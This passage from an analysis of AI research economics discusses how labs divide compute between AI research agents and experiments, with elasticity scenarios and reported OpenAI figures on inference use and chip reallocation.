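so the agents add nothing. At an elasticity of 1, output still rises 7x, and at 2 it rises 29x. A laboratory with low elasticity would do better to use fewer agents. If it gave them 10% of its compute in return for 20 times the labour, output would rise 1.7x. Cheaper inference helps because it leaves more chips for experiments, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling stays at 2x even if the agents cost nothing to run.

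Economic models don't always include this competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, says that a lack of experiment compute could hold back AI progress but leaves it out of its calculations. Laboratories publish almost no data on how they divide compute between agents and experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give its current size. OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.

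OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor for progress" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. In August, after it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models. This supports OpenAI's claim because they evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, though OpenAI doesn't say how useful those experiments were.
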